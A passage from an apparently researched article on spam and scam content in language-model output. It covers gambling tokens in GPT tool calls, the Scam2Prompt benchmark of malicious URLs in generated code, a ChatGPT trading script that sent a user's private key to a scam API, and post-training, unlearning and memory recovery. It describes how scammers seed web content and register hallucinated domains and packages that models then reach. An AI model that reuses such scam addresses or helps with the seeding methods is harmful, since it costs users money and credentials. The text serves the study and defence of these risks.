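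GPT-5.4 had the same problem. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, an undated post, a company reports that its live system wrote lottery phrases instead of updating a customer's insurance details. The company was using the model without reasoning or parallel tool calls, and said the fault had begun the week before, though it had changed nothing on its side. A second company reported the same problem.

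By April, according to 爱范儿, Chinese programmers were joking about the ads. Someone who bought GPT access through a reseller asked whether hackers had hijacked the service, because it kept producing lottery ads. Others congratulated the buyer, saying the ads proved that the model was a genuine GPT.

### OpenAI's replies and the later reports

In the main discussion, OpenAI's support account asked for the exact characters and steps to reproduce them, and whether other models did the same. It later asked for the IDs of affected requests. On July 24 (July 25 in 爱范儿's account, probably because of the time difference), it wrote that OpenAI knew of the issue and expected future model updates to fix it. It did not explain the cause, and no later explanation from OpenAI is known.

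In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a user describes scheduled tasks that ran normally but ended with internal-looking data and phrases such as "daily lottery". From August, ChatGPT users also found gambling and adult phrases at the end of the titles ChatGPT gives their conversations. 爱范儿 reports that these phrases became rarer in titles in September and had almost disappeared from answers. On October 16, Pinheiro received a phone notification about a conversation in Portuguese that began with the Chinese characters 彩在线, which suggest an online lottery.

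None of these later reports identifies the model. ChatGPT probably uses a separate, smaller model to write titles, so these reports are not evidence about GPT-6, and no known report names GPT-6 as the source of gambling text. The forum posts show that the fault affected several models and customers, but they don't show how often it occurs per tool call, and nobody has published a rate.

### Hacking and hidden advertising

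The phrases are much more likely to come from the models or OpenAI's systems than from any customer's account. Unrelated customers saw the same phrases, which a break-in at one company couldn't explain. For example, a Thai fragment meaning "read the full text" appears in the reports on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-5.4. The developer who asked whether ChatGPT had been hacked had also found no sign of a break-in.

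It is very unlikely that OpenAI was testing covert advertising, as another forum user suspected. The phrases appeared in front of programmers who mostly couldn't read them, they broke the software of paying customers, and the published examples contain no link to follow. They also match a vocabulary that OpenAI had been using since 2024.

### Spam removed too late

A developer might build the vocabulary from raw web text before cleaning it. The spam phrases would then still have their own tokens but would rarely appear in the training data. 爱范儿 favors this account, which explains well why GPT-4o fails to repeat these tokens. It would also explain why earlier tests that extracted training text from GPT models did not produce large amounts of Chinese spam.

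Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the spam stayed in the pretraining data, where the phrases occur side by side, and was missing only from later training. The model would then have learned that gambling phrases go together without learning what they mean. This fits their observation that a model given one polluted token tends to answer with others, and it fits the long chains of lottery names in the 2026 logs. GPT-5 also recognized 18 of the 49 tokens, which suggests that any cleaning was incomplete. Both accounts may be partly right, with most of the spam removed and some left in.

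Neither account explains why the fault appeared when it did. GPT-4.1 has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and repeats polluted tokens just as badly, yet the developer of the telephone assistant never saw the fault with it. A spam-filled vocabulary may be necessary for the fault, but something else must have changed by GPT-5.2.

### A failure at the control tokens

In most of the reports, the spam appears where the model should have written a control token. GPT-5.2 added it after a finished command, and the title model added it after a finished title, when each should have stopped. In the Codex logs, the spam comes between the tool's name and the word "json", where OpenAI's published message format for gpt-oss has a control token.

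爱范儿 concludes from the titles that the model fails to stop when a title is complete and so has to generate more text. One title continued into the model's private reasoning, including a reminder to use one to four Chinese words. Sometimes the extra word is related to the title. For example, a title about the happiness of Sisyphus ended with "entertainment manager", a term from gambling sites. At other times the extra word is junk, and much of the junk in the model's Chinese vocabulary is gambling spam.

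OpenAI has confirmed a similar fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from the Codex team, describes a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format. The bug led to token sequences unlike those the model had trained on, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

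If a program wrongly blocks the control token a model would otherwise write, the model has to write the next most probable token, which could be a polluted one because the position is so unfamiliar. The case that stopped after the developer removed a limit of zero tool calls would fit this explanation, since the model had been told to make a call that the limit may have blocked. But Tibo's example switches into fluent, relevant Korean and contains no gambling text, and the Codex team was already releasing a fix in October 2025, about three months before the first gambling reports. OpenAI has not connected the bug to the gambling text.

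### Polluted fine-tuning data

A Chinese user in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's discussion blamed a polluted dataset in fine-tuning, which is part of post-training. If some example tool calls contained spam, the model would learn to put spam in its own tool calls. This would explain why the spam is connected with tool calls and why it started suddenly with GPT-5.2. The main objection is that nobody has seen such data, and it is not obvious how lottery slogans would get into examples of file editing.

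Reinforcement learning could have had the same effect without any polluted examples. If a model in training occasionally writes a stray token before "json", and the software ignores it and runs the tool anyway, the model still gets its reward for completing the task. Training then does not discourage the stray token and may even reinforce it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces another verbal habit to this stage. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins too often, partly because a reward signal favored them. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the habit came back. A similar delay could explain why gambling phrases persisted from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, though OpenAI has not said that the gambling phrases and the creature words have the same kind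 of origin.

On present evidence, the most likely explanation is that a model or its sampling program fails at a control token, and a spam phrase from the vocabulary appears in its place. It is not known whether the failure comes from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a software bug. A comparison with other companies' models would help, but the claims about them conflict and come without examples. 爱范儿 writes that models with clean vocabularies have never had the problem, while a reply to the report on scheduled tasks mentions similar faults in Google's Gemini.

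### Single tokens and recited passages

A model can write "win the lottery every day" without having memorized an advertisement, because the whole slogan is a single token in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model only has to choose that token once from 200,000 options, whereas reciting a 50-token scam notice takes 50 correct choices in a row.

In the published outputs, the model seems to have chosen each Chinese phrase separately rather than copied a passage. In the GPT-5.2-Chat example, no Chinese phrase is longer than seven characters, and the phrases do not form sentences. The example contains no offer, phone number or web address. None of this would count as a long match with training text. The order of the phrases might still come from a spam page, since such pages are often just lists of keywords, but checking this would require OpenAI's training data.

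The gambling phrases are therefore good evidence that spam shaped the vocabulary, but only weak evidence that GPT models recite scam templates. They also differ from scam templates in the harm they do, because a lottery name in a tool call is more likely to break a program than to cost anyone money. A reader of Chinese could still search for the site, however.

### Advertisement-like sounds in voice mode

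ChatGPT's voice mode has produced something closer to a full advertisement. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* reports that when OpenAI updated the feature in 2025, it listed unprompted sounds among the known problems, including snippets resembling ads, random noises and background music. One user reported that ChatGPT had played an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, at a time when OpenAI did not serve any.

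OpenAI describes the sounds as hallucinations, and very little else is known about them. Podcasts and radio recordings contain many advertisements, so a model trained on them could have memorized some. It could equally have learned what advertisements sound like and made up new ones. A word-for-word match between the model's output and a real advertisement would suggest memorization, but none is known.

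## Scam web addresses in generated code

A scam address in a generated program can cost the user money as soon as the program runs, whereas the gambling phrases in GPT output mostly break software. In the main study of the problem, an average of 4.24% of the programs written by four 2024 models contained an address flagged as malicious. The requests came from the text of scam sites, so the rate for everyday coding is probably far lower. The models could not use search, but they had not necessarily memorized the addresses. In several published examples, a model could have built the address from a name in the request.

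### A trading script that gave away a private key

On November 21, 2024, a cryptocurrency trader known as r_ocky.eth reported losing about $2,500 to a program that ChatGPT had written for him. He wanted a bot to buy tokens on Pump.fun, a trading site on the Solana blockchain. *Scam2Prompt*, by Zhiyang Chen, Tara Saba and colleagues at the University of Toronto, describes the conversation. ChatGPT first wrote a script for Ethereum, a different blockchain, and then a general one for Solana. Neither contained a scam address. When the trader said the script had to buy from Pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote code that contacted a service called SolanaAPIs and sent it his wallet's private key.

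A private key is a secret number that lets anyone who has it spend everything in a wallet. Honest trading services don't ask for it, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction with the key and send only the signature. The code openly required the key, with a field named "private_key" and a comment telling the user to fill in his own. The script ran only after the trader had taken its error messages back to ChatGPT several times, and his wallet was empty within 30 minutes.

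heise online's *ChatGPT: Code with fraudulent API costs programmers 2500 US dollars* adds that he had used his main wallet and was in a hurry. He was probably not the only victim. According to Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, another wallet that he linked to the thief had collected more than $100,000.

The operators had prepared for this kind of request. Pump.fun had no official API, the interface through which one program sends instructions to another, so traders looked for unofficial ones. The SolanaAPIs documentation offered token purchases on Pump.fun through Solana, in nearly the same words the trader had used. Chen and colleagues report that the operators had posted this documentation on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site where developers share APIs.

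*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025), written for the security company Netcraft, describes the campaign. The operators wrote blog tutorials and forum answers and set up dozens of GitHub repositories. They used several fake accounts, with profile pictures and believable coding histories, to share a trading bot that contained the scam address. At least five people reused the bot's harmful code in public projects of their own, and AI coding tools appear to have helped write some of these projects. In August 2025, the service was still online, though its main address had moved from .com to .net.

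ChatGPT most likely found the scam by searching the web during the conversation, which it could have done even if no model had ever trained on it. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, instead called the theft a case of AI poisoning, in which scammers plant material in a model's training data. But the trader's screenshot shows a list of sources, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, and OpenAI's help pages describe cited web sources as a sign that ChatGPT has used search. The domain was also only two months old, whereas the training data of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, ended in October 2023.

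### From scam sites to coding requests

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether models also write scam addresses without search. Their automated test, also called Scam2Prompt, has five stages:

1. **Collecting scam sites.** The researchers combined two public blocklists, one with 187,555 addresses from the wallet maker MetaMask and one with 119,828 from the security firm PhishFort. They kept the 28,570 pages that were still online and readable as plain text.
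2. **Writing requests.** A program extracted the visible text of each page and gave it to three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. Each model wrote short requests for code or for a suitable API, using several keywords from the page. This produced 265,114 requests.
3. **Generating code.** GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 answered the requests under greedy decoding.
4. **Judging the addresses.** A program extracted every web address from the code and looked it up in three detectors: ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. If any of them flagged an address, the whole program counted as malicious.
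5. **Checking the requests.** Three of the researchers read the requests they had selected for a benchmark, a fixed test for other models, and removed unsuitable ones by majority vote.

The requests that passed look ordinary. *Scam2Prompt*'s examples include requests for a program that checks a passenger in for an international flight through Skyroutez and for code that connects to the payment system of a shop called YourDrsStore.

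Across the twelve combinations of request writer and coding model, the share of malicious programs ranged from 3.19%, when Llama 4 Scout wrote the requests and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the code, to 5.94%, when GPT-4o-mini wrote the requests and GPT-4o wrote the code. The 4.24% is the unweighted average of these rates. Of all 1,056,132 programs, 43,813 were malicious, or 4.15%. When the researchers repeated the test on the two OpenAI models with more random sampling, the rates were between 4.19% and 5.09%.

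Some of the flagged addresses were missing from the two blocklists. The researchers reported them to MetaMask, which confirmed 62 as scam sites and added them to its list.

### Results for models from 2025

All four models wrote a malicious program for 3,150 of the requests, about 1.2% of the total. Of these, 1,991 named a known scam address and 1,159 did not. The benchmark in the 2025 preprint of *Scam2Prompt* contains 1,559 requests, made up of all 1,159 that did not name a known scam address and a random 400 of those that did. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, leaves out 182 requests that did not call for code, such as requests to summarize a page or explain how to open an account.

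The remaining 1,377 requests form Innoc2Scam-bench. About half (704) concern cryptocurrency. The rest cover many subjects, including online shops, investment and software that collects data from websites.

Chen and colleagues gave the benchmark to seven models released in 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests led to a malicious program, compared with 12.7% to 43.8% in the preprint. The table also gives the rates for the 637 requests that all seven models answered with code.

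| Model | Malicious, all 1,377 requests | Requests blocked by a filter | Malicious, 637 shared requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 553 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24 | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 115 | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 18 | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 1 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 3 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 12 | 49.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first mostly because its content filter blocked 40% of the requests. On the shared requests, its difference from GPT-5 is not statistically significant. GPT-5 also gave no complete program for 126 requests, mostly because it wrote prose instead of code. Both models still did clearly better than the other five on the shared requests, so filters don't fully explain the results.

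Adding a safety filter made almost no difference. The researchers tried NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails with a classifier that looks for fraud and malware. It flagged 8 of the 3,441 malicious programs (0.23%) and none of the requests. This is unsurprising, because the classifier reads the code without looking up the addresses, and code that calls a scam service can look just like code that calls a legitimate one. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check its addresses worked better, but only lowered the malicious rate from 50% to 29%.

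### Why these are not rates for everyday coding

Chen and colleagues told the request-writing models to produce the requests "most likely to direct a large language model (LLM) to this specific webpage". The 4.24% rate therefore applies to requests about services that scammers advertise. A programmer who wants to sort a spreadsheet or fix a login form rarely needs an unfamiliar company's web address. No known study has measured the rate for a representative sample of coding requests.

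The instructions for the coding models probably raised the rate too, because they called for finished, "production-ready" code and nothing else except comments. A model could still add a warning as a comment, but it had little opportunity to ask which service the user meant. In ordinary use, an assistant might ask or leave the address blank.

The benchmark is far more selective because it contains only requests that had already made four models fail, so the rise from about 4% to as much as 47% does not mean that models got worse between 2024 and 2025.

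The benchmark contains only requests on which GPT-4o had failed, so a later run of GPT-4o is a better baseline for comparing newer models. In that run, in November 2025, it failed on only 50% of the requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime. The detectors may also have changed their lists, or the first failures may have been partly due to chance. Four of the seven newer models came within seven percentage points of GPT-4o's new rate, so on these requests they were only slightly safer than a model from 2024.

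The totals also depend on the detectors. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of test requests, notes that the labels for malicious code come only from automated detectors. These detectors are not fully independent of the sites that the test started from, because one of them, ChainPatrol, consults MetaMask's blocklist, which was one of the two sources of those sites. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can wrongly flag an honest site that hackers took over temporarily, and can miss a new scam. They expect both errors to be small because they used three detectors, but counting an address as malicious after a single flag makes false alarms more likely.

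An address can also turn malicious after a model has learned it. Programmers often put an invented domain in documentation as a placeholder. The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026) describes one that now shows Windows users a page designed to get a harmful command onto their computers. Ahmed's *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found placeholder domains of this kind in 359,000 GitHub files. A model that repeats such an address may have memorized a harmless example, but a detector will now count the address as a scam.

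### Remembered or composed

Chen and colleagues conclude that the scam addresses were already in the models' weights. Turning search off rules out the web as a source, but a model can also copy an address from the request or make up one that happens to exist.

Some of the results must come from models copying scam addresses out of the requests. Among the 3,150 requests on which all four models failed, 63% named a known scam address. Using an address from the request is poor judgment, but it isn't evidence that the model memorized the address. The paper does not give this share for all 43,813 malicious programs, so readers cannot subtract these cases from the 4.24%.

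Requests that name no address often name the business instead, as in the paper's most detailed example. The original scam site, a service for hiding the origin of bitcoins, used the name "yomixio" under .com. The request asked for a script that uses "the YoMix.IO API". Ten of the eleven models wrote code with an address that used "yomix" under .io, a different domain that the detectors also flagged, and GPT-5 refused. The ten models didn't need to have memorized the address, because the brand name in the request already has the form of one. Grok's code includes a comment that the address is assumed and that the user should check it in the documentation.

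Other examples fit the same pattern. One benchmark request is about "the Sophon network", and the models produced flagged addresses made up of the words "api", "sophon" and "network". Another asks for data from a betting site called Xotanex, such as the probability of Trump ending the war in Ukraine within 90 days. The page for that bet was almost certainly written after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. The site itself may be older, so the model could have seen its address in training, but it could also have added a common ending such as ".com" to the name.

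If models often compose addresses, that would also explain why including the scam address in a request made so little difference. Six of the seven newer models had a higher malicious rate on requests without a scam address than on requests with one. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rates were 48.8% without and 42.7% with. Chen and colleagues think safety measures catch the more obvious cases. But a model may also be able to work out the address from a distinctive brand name almost as well as if the request had included it.

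The best evidence for memorization is still that all four original models produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, out of 3,395 to 3,737 for each model. Chen and colleagues attribute the overlap to training data that the three companies behind these models collect from the public web. However, all four models received the same requests, and when a request names a brand, they will often guess the same domain.

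The models' output overlapped much less for complete addresses, which include the part after the domain. All four models produced 1,119 addresses in common, about 15% of the average model's total, compared with 57% for domains. This difference would be expected if the models took the domain from the request and made up the rest. It could also arise if they remembered domains from their training data but not the exact address of each function, so it doesn't show where the domains came from.

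Results for models of different sizes are weak evidence for guessing rather than memorization. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark on three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and found malicious rates of 34.9%, 41.6% and 41.2%. Larger models usually memorize more, as the GPT-Neo tests showed, but here the rate stopped rising at 12 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the smallest model had a lower rate because it completed fewer of the tasks.

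*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested whether six models could correctly name the owner of a GitHub repository, which is part of its address. The models were wrong 0.9% of the time for repositories from before 2019, but 92.4% of the time for those published in 2025. All six sometimes used the repository's name as the owner's name, much as a model might turn a brand into a domain. Models therefore seem to recall the addresses of old, well-known repositories and make up addresses for new ones. Most scam sites are probably more like the new repositories, because these sites are recent and few honest pages mention them.

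The distinction also matters for the 62 sites that MetaMask added to its list. Chen and colleagues reason that these sites had probably escaped detection for over a year, because the models' training data ended in August 2024 at the latest. That follows only if the models had learned the addresses in training. If a model made up an address, a scammer could have registered it later.

The models may well have memorized some of the addresses, especially those that scammers promoted as heavily as SolanaAPIs. Comparing each domain's registration date with the models' training cutoffs would identify many that they could not have memorized. The researchers could also repeat the requests without the brand names and see which addresses still appear. The paper reports neither test.

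### Login pages at unregistered addresses

Netcraft ran a simpler test in 2025, asking models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. One question came from an imaginary user who had lost a bookmark. Rashid reports that the answers contained 131 different hostnames (full site names such as "login" plus a domain) on 97 domains:

| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
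|---|---|---|
| The correct brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner with no active site there | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated, legitimate business | 5 | 5% |

This breakdown lists none of the 97 domains as a phishing site, but criminals could register the unclaimed ones and put fake login pages there. Rashid writes that smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global companies and suggests that they appear less often in training data. This fits the GitHub experiment, since a model has to guess an address that appears too rarely in its training data to be memorized.

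Rashid also concludes that more than one in three users could end up on a site that the brand doesn't own. The test doesn't support this, because it counted each domain once, no matter how many answers included it. If a model gave a bank's correct address 99 times and an invented one once, half of the domains would be wrong but only 1% of the answers would be. Netcraft also sells services that detect and take down phishing sites, so it has a commercial interest in making the risk look large.

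Netcraft found one real phishing page in an AI answer. Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models, answered a question about the Wells Fargo login page with a fake page hosted on Google's free website service. Perplexity searches the web, so this is more like the trader's case than like memorization.

Programs often load scripts or style sheets from other sites. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) explains that if a model gives an invented or expired address for one of these files, an attacker can register the domain and control what the program loads.

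Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the term "phantom squatting" for registering web addresses that language models make up. In one of its scenarios, a coding assistant writes a plausible address for an employee benefits portal, and an attacker then registers it. Deleting scam pages from the training data would not prevent this, because the address does not have to appear there.

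### Package names in a test of 2026 models

The published results for Innoc2Scam-bench include no models released after 2025. The closest test of newer models concerns packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that a program downloads by name from a public registry. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and publish malware under it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers from five leading 2026 models to Python and JavaScript requests and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one such mention. These rates are close to those of commercial models from 2024.

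All five models invented 104 of the same names, so agreement between models does not prove that they memorized a real address. However, 104 is far fewer than the 2,029 domains in the Scam2Prompt results.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed. The models may have learned these names from training data, or the attackers may have picked plausible names that models now guess too. In one case the suggestion came first, because somebody registered the invented name and uploaded malware under it after Churilov had finished his runs.

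## Whether post-training removes memorized text or hides it

Post-training makes models recite their training data much less often, but much of the text they stop reciting is still stored in their weights. Several experiments have recovered passages that a model had apparently lost. The experiments used books and general web text, including some code, so applying their results to scam templates requires further assumptions.

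### Gone, hidden or blocked

Suppose a base model has memorized the parcel notice invented earlier, but users of the assistant built from it never see the notice. The notice may be gone from the weights. It may still be there, but the assistant almost never reaches a point where it would write the notice. Or the assistant may write it occasionally, but a filter blocks those answers.

Users can't tell whether memorized text has been removed or only hidden, but the difference matters to anyone who changes the model or runs it elsewhere. Hidden text can return after further training, and a filter on a company's servers doesn't protect people who download the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removal, which targets the influence of training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs.

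Removing memorized text is harder than hiding it. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation and can make the model worse, and that complete and permanent erasure is hard to guarantee. The usual standard for success is a model retrained from scratch without the text. Even that model may complete the text if near-copies remain in the data, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found when they deleted only exact copies.

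A model may still store a passage that no test could extract. Cooper and colleagues calculated how high a probability Llama 3.1 70B must assign to a 50-token passage from a book before ordinary predictability stops being a plausible explanation, using a comparable text from outside the training data as the baseline. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, or an average of only about 0.29 to 0.38 per token. A passage that improbable would never be seen in the model's output, but its probability can show that the model has stored something of it.

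### A simplified calculation

Hidden text can look exactly like removed text in a test. To see why, split the probability that a model writes a scam template unasked into two factors:

P(template) = P(model continues as a web page) × P(template, given that it does)

This is a simplified aid, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a base model with no prompt begins a web page half the time, and one in 500 of those pages is the template:

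0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001

Post-training teaches the model to answer a user instead. If that cuts the first factor to 0.0001 and changes nothing else, the result is:

0.0001 × 0.002 = 0.0000002

The template now appears once in 5 million answers instead of once in 1,000. Somebody who checked 100,000 answers would have a 98% chance of not finding it. But once the model starts writing a web page, the probability that it produces the template is still 0.002. A service that gave a billion answers would produce it about 200 times.

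Removing the template from the weights would lower the second factor. A filter would change neither factor, only what the user sees.

Real models don't switch neatly between two modes, and an assistant can start producing a template in the middle of an ordinary answer. The second factor can also vary with the preceding text, though the variation may be modest for well-memorized passages. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon models with around 10 billion parameters on openings of web pages, both alone and with other text around them. The memorized continuations stayed largely the same. The added text suppressed some borderline cases, but it also made some previously unextractable passages extractable.

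### The same books before and after post-training

If post-training mainly lowers the first factor, memorized text should come back when further training undoes that change. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has released both as a base model and as an assistant. They measured how much of a book the model reproduced, across many outputs combined, in exact runs of at least five words.

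| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book's words reproduced |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Assistant | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Assistant after further training on another author's novels | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The further training did not include the test books, so it can't have supplied the missing text. Text from two French novels also reappeared, although all the new training text was in English.

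A control experiment on three other assistants, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, supports the same explanation. After training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, the models reproduced about as much of a test book as they did after training on a modern author. After training on machine-written stories, they reproduced very little. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data, and the researchers think that training a model on such text again restores its access to what it has memorized.

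Most of the matches are short, so the percentages make the copying look more extensive than it is. When the three assistants had trained on a different author's books, 76.6% of the words they reproduced were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The longest runs still exceeded 460 words. Before the extra training, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books.

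Llama's recovery was also incomplete. Post-training may have erased part of the books, or the further training may simply not have brought everything back.

Commercial assistants can store far more training text than they normally output. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT, although it seldom recited any in normal use. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long stretches of books from four assistants. The share of one novel they recovered ranged from 4% to nearly the whole text. Both teams were trying to extract text, so their results don't measure how often assistants recite it in ordinary use.

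### A smaller reduction for web text

Scam templates come from the web, and post-training may suppress web text less than it suppresses books. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3, an assistant built from it. They gave each model the first 64 tokens of a web passage and counted a success if the model's next 32 tokens overlapped with the original by more than half. For books, they used 200 tokens of context and 50 of continuation. For creative writing, they measured how many 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive words or word parts) in the output also occur in the Pile.

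| Stage | Web passages recited | Book passages recited | 11-grams found in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4% | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| After training on example answers | 22.1% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| After full post-training | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% |

Post-training cut recitation of books by more than 90%, but of web passages by only 40%. The difference may come partly from the tests, since the book test requires a longer continuation.

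The web test supplies the start of a page, which makes the model more likely to continue it as a web page, so the result is closer to the second factor than to the product of both. On this reading, post-training lowers the second factor for web text, contrary to the assumption in the calculation, but leaves about 60% of it. The true reduction could be smaller if the assistant sometimes replied to the passage instead of continuing it, because the test would count that as a failure to recite even if the passage was still stored.

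### Passages that disappear and return

A model can also recover a passage during ordinary training without seeing it again. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, had seen only once, early in pretraining. They chose complex passages to exclude simple patterns such as number sequences. They gave saved versions of each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the token edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the original text.

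The models never memorized most of the passages. A model's accuracy on those it did memorize rose and fell from one saved version to the next, with no overall trend. Pythia could not complete some passages after 10,000 training steps but could by step 19,000.

One example is a blog disclaimer that advises readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. At step 10,000, Pythia wrote most of the sentence and then began repeating itself about a friend who was a teacher. By step 15,000, it also wrote the sentence's unusual ending. Blogs often share such disclaimers, so similar text in the later training data may have helped. The researchers ruled this out as far as they could by repeating the analysis without passages that shared 30 tokens with other training text, but looser copies may have remained.

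Duan and colleagues tested whether the missing passages were still in the weights by adding a small amount of random noise to every weight. They did this 200 times and kept the best completion. The noise brought back passages that the model would later recover by itself, but not passages that it had never memorized or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 times from the unchanged model did not reliably recover the missing passages. Random noise contains no information about a particular text, so the passages must still have been in the weights even while the model failed to reproduce them.

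Both models are small, and the changes happened during pretraining rather than post-training. But post-training also changes the weights, and if it affects stored text in a similar way, an assistant that doesn't repeat memorized text in a test could repeat it in the same test after an update.

### The effect of 30 billion more tokens

Training on other data can remove memorized text, but may do so slowly. DFM Decoder is the Comma model trained on another 30 billion tokens, or 1.5% of what Comma had already received. Barmina and colleagues gave both models the same document openings from the Common Pile. The share of outputs containing long matches with that corpus fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%.

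With no prompt, the drop was much larger because DFM Decoder mostly writes Danish. This is a clear example of a change in the first factor. The model seldom begins an English document by itself, but it still recites English text when a prompt supplies the beginning.

A third of the new training data came from the Common Pile itself, which probably slowed the forgetting. Post-training that includes no web pages might erase more. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models forgot inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. But those models then trained on three times as much text as they had already seen, far more than post-training normally provides.

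Barmina and colleagues point out that a fair comparison with an assistant would also require searching its post-training data, because the assistant could have learned some of the matching text there.

### Training a model not to recite

Ordinary post-training reduces recitation as a side effect. Chen, Brahman and colleagues developed a method, ParaPO, that targets it directly. They tested a model on a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages it recited most accurately. Another model paraphrased each one. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase, using this loss:

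loss = −log σ(β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log [π(x) / π₀(x)])

Here x is the memorized passage and y is its paraphrase. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the memorized passage.

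The table shows the results for the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Its initial score for books is slightly lower here than in the comparison with Tulu.

| Test | Before ParaPO | After ParaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Web passages recited | 33.4% | 21.6% |
| Book passages recited | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| 11-grams found in the Pile, creative writing | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Public-domain books and poems recited on request | 26.5% | 1.5% |
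| General knowledge | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics | 58.0% | 53.5% |
| Reasoning | 63.3% | 59.8% |

None of the test passages were in the ParaPO training set, so the model had learned a general tendency to avoid recitation. The main drawback was that it also lost nearly all its ability to quote a famous text when asked. The side effects differed by model. Qwen2.5 7B improved slightly in mathematics, from 83.5% to 86.5%, but its recitation of web passages fell only from 35.3% to 29.5%.

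A version of ParaPO that lets the system prompt allow or forbid copying shows that the text is still in the weights. The researchers trained Tulu 3 to follow this instruction and mixed in general training examples to limit the side effects. With the same weights, the model recited 7.6% of web passages and 10.5% of the requested books and poems when copying was forbidden, and 16.1% and 27.5% when it was allowed. Without the ParaPO training, telling Tulu 3 not to copy reduced recitation of web passages only from 19.9% to 16.0%.

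ParaPO may do little against short scam notices. In stories written by Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the share of 11-grams found in the Pile from 17.3% to 14.0%, but the share of five-grams hardly changed (99.0% to 98.4%). Chen, Brahman and colleagues suspect that the model learns to stop after it has recited a long stretch. The mailbox notice has only about 20 tokens, so the model might finish it before stopping.

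Paraphrasing memorized text also helps less with scams than with copyright, because a reworded phishing notice can still persuade somebody to give up a password.

### Unlearning and recovery

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, updating the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Another, negative preference optimization, treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer.

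Unlearning methods work on the text that a developer selects but have little effect on other text. When Chen, Brahman and colleagues used them on a set of books, the share of book passages that Llama 3.1 8B recited fell from 15.6% to at most 0.4%. The share of web passages it recited fell only from 33.4% to about 28%, and its creative writing overlapped with the Pile about as much as before. A developer who wanted a model to unlearn scam templates would therefore have to find the templates first.

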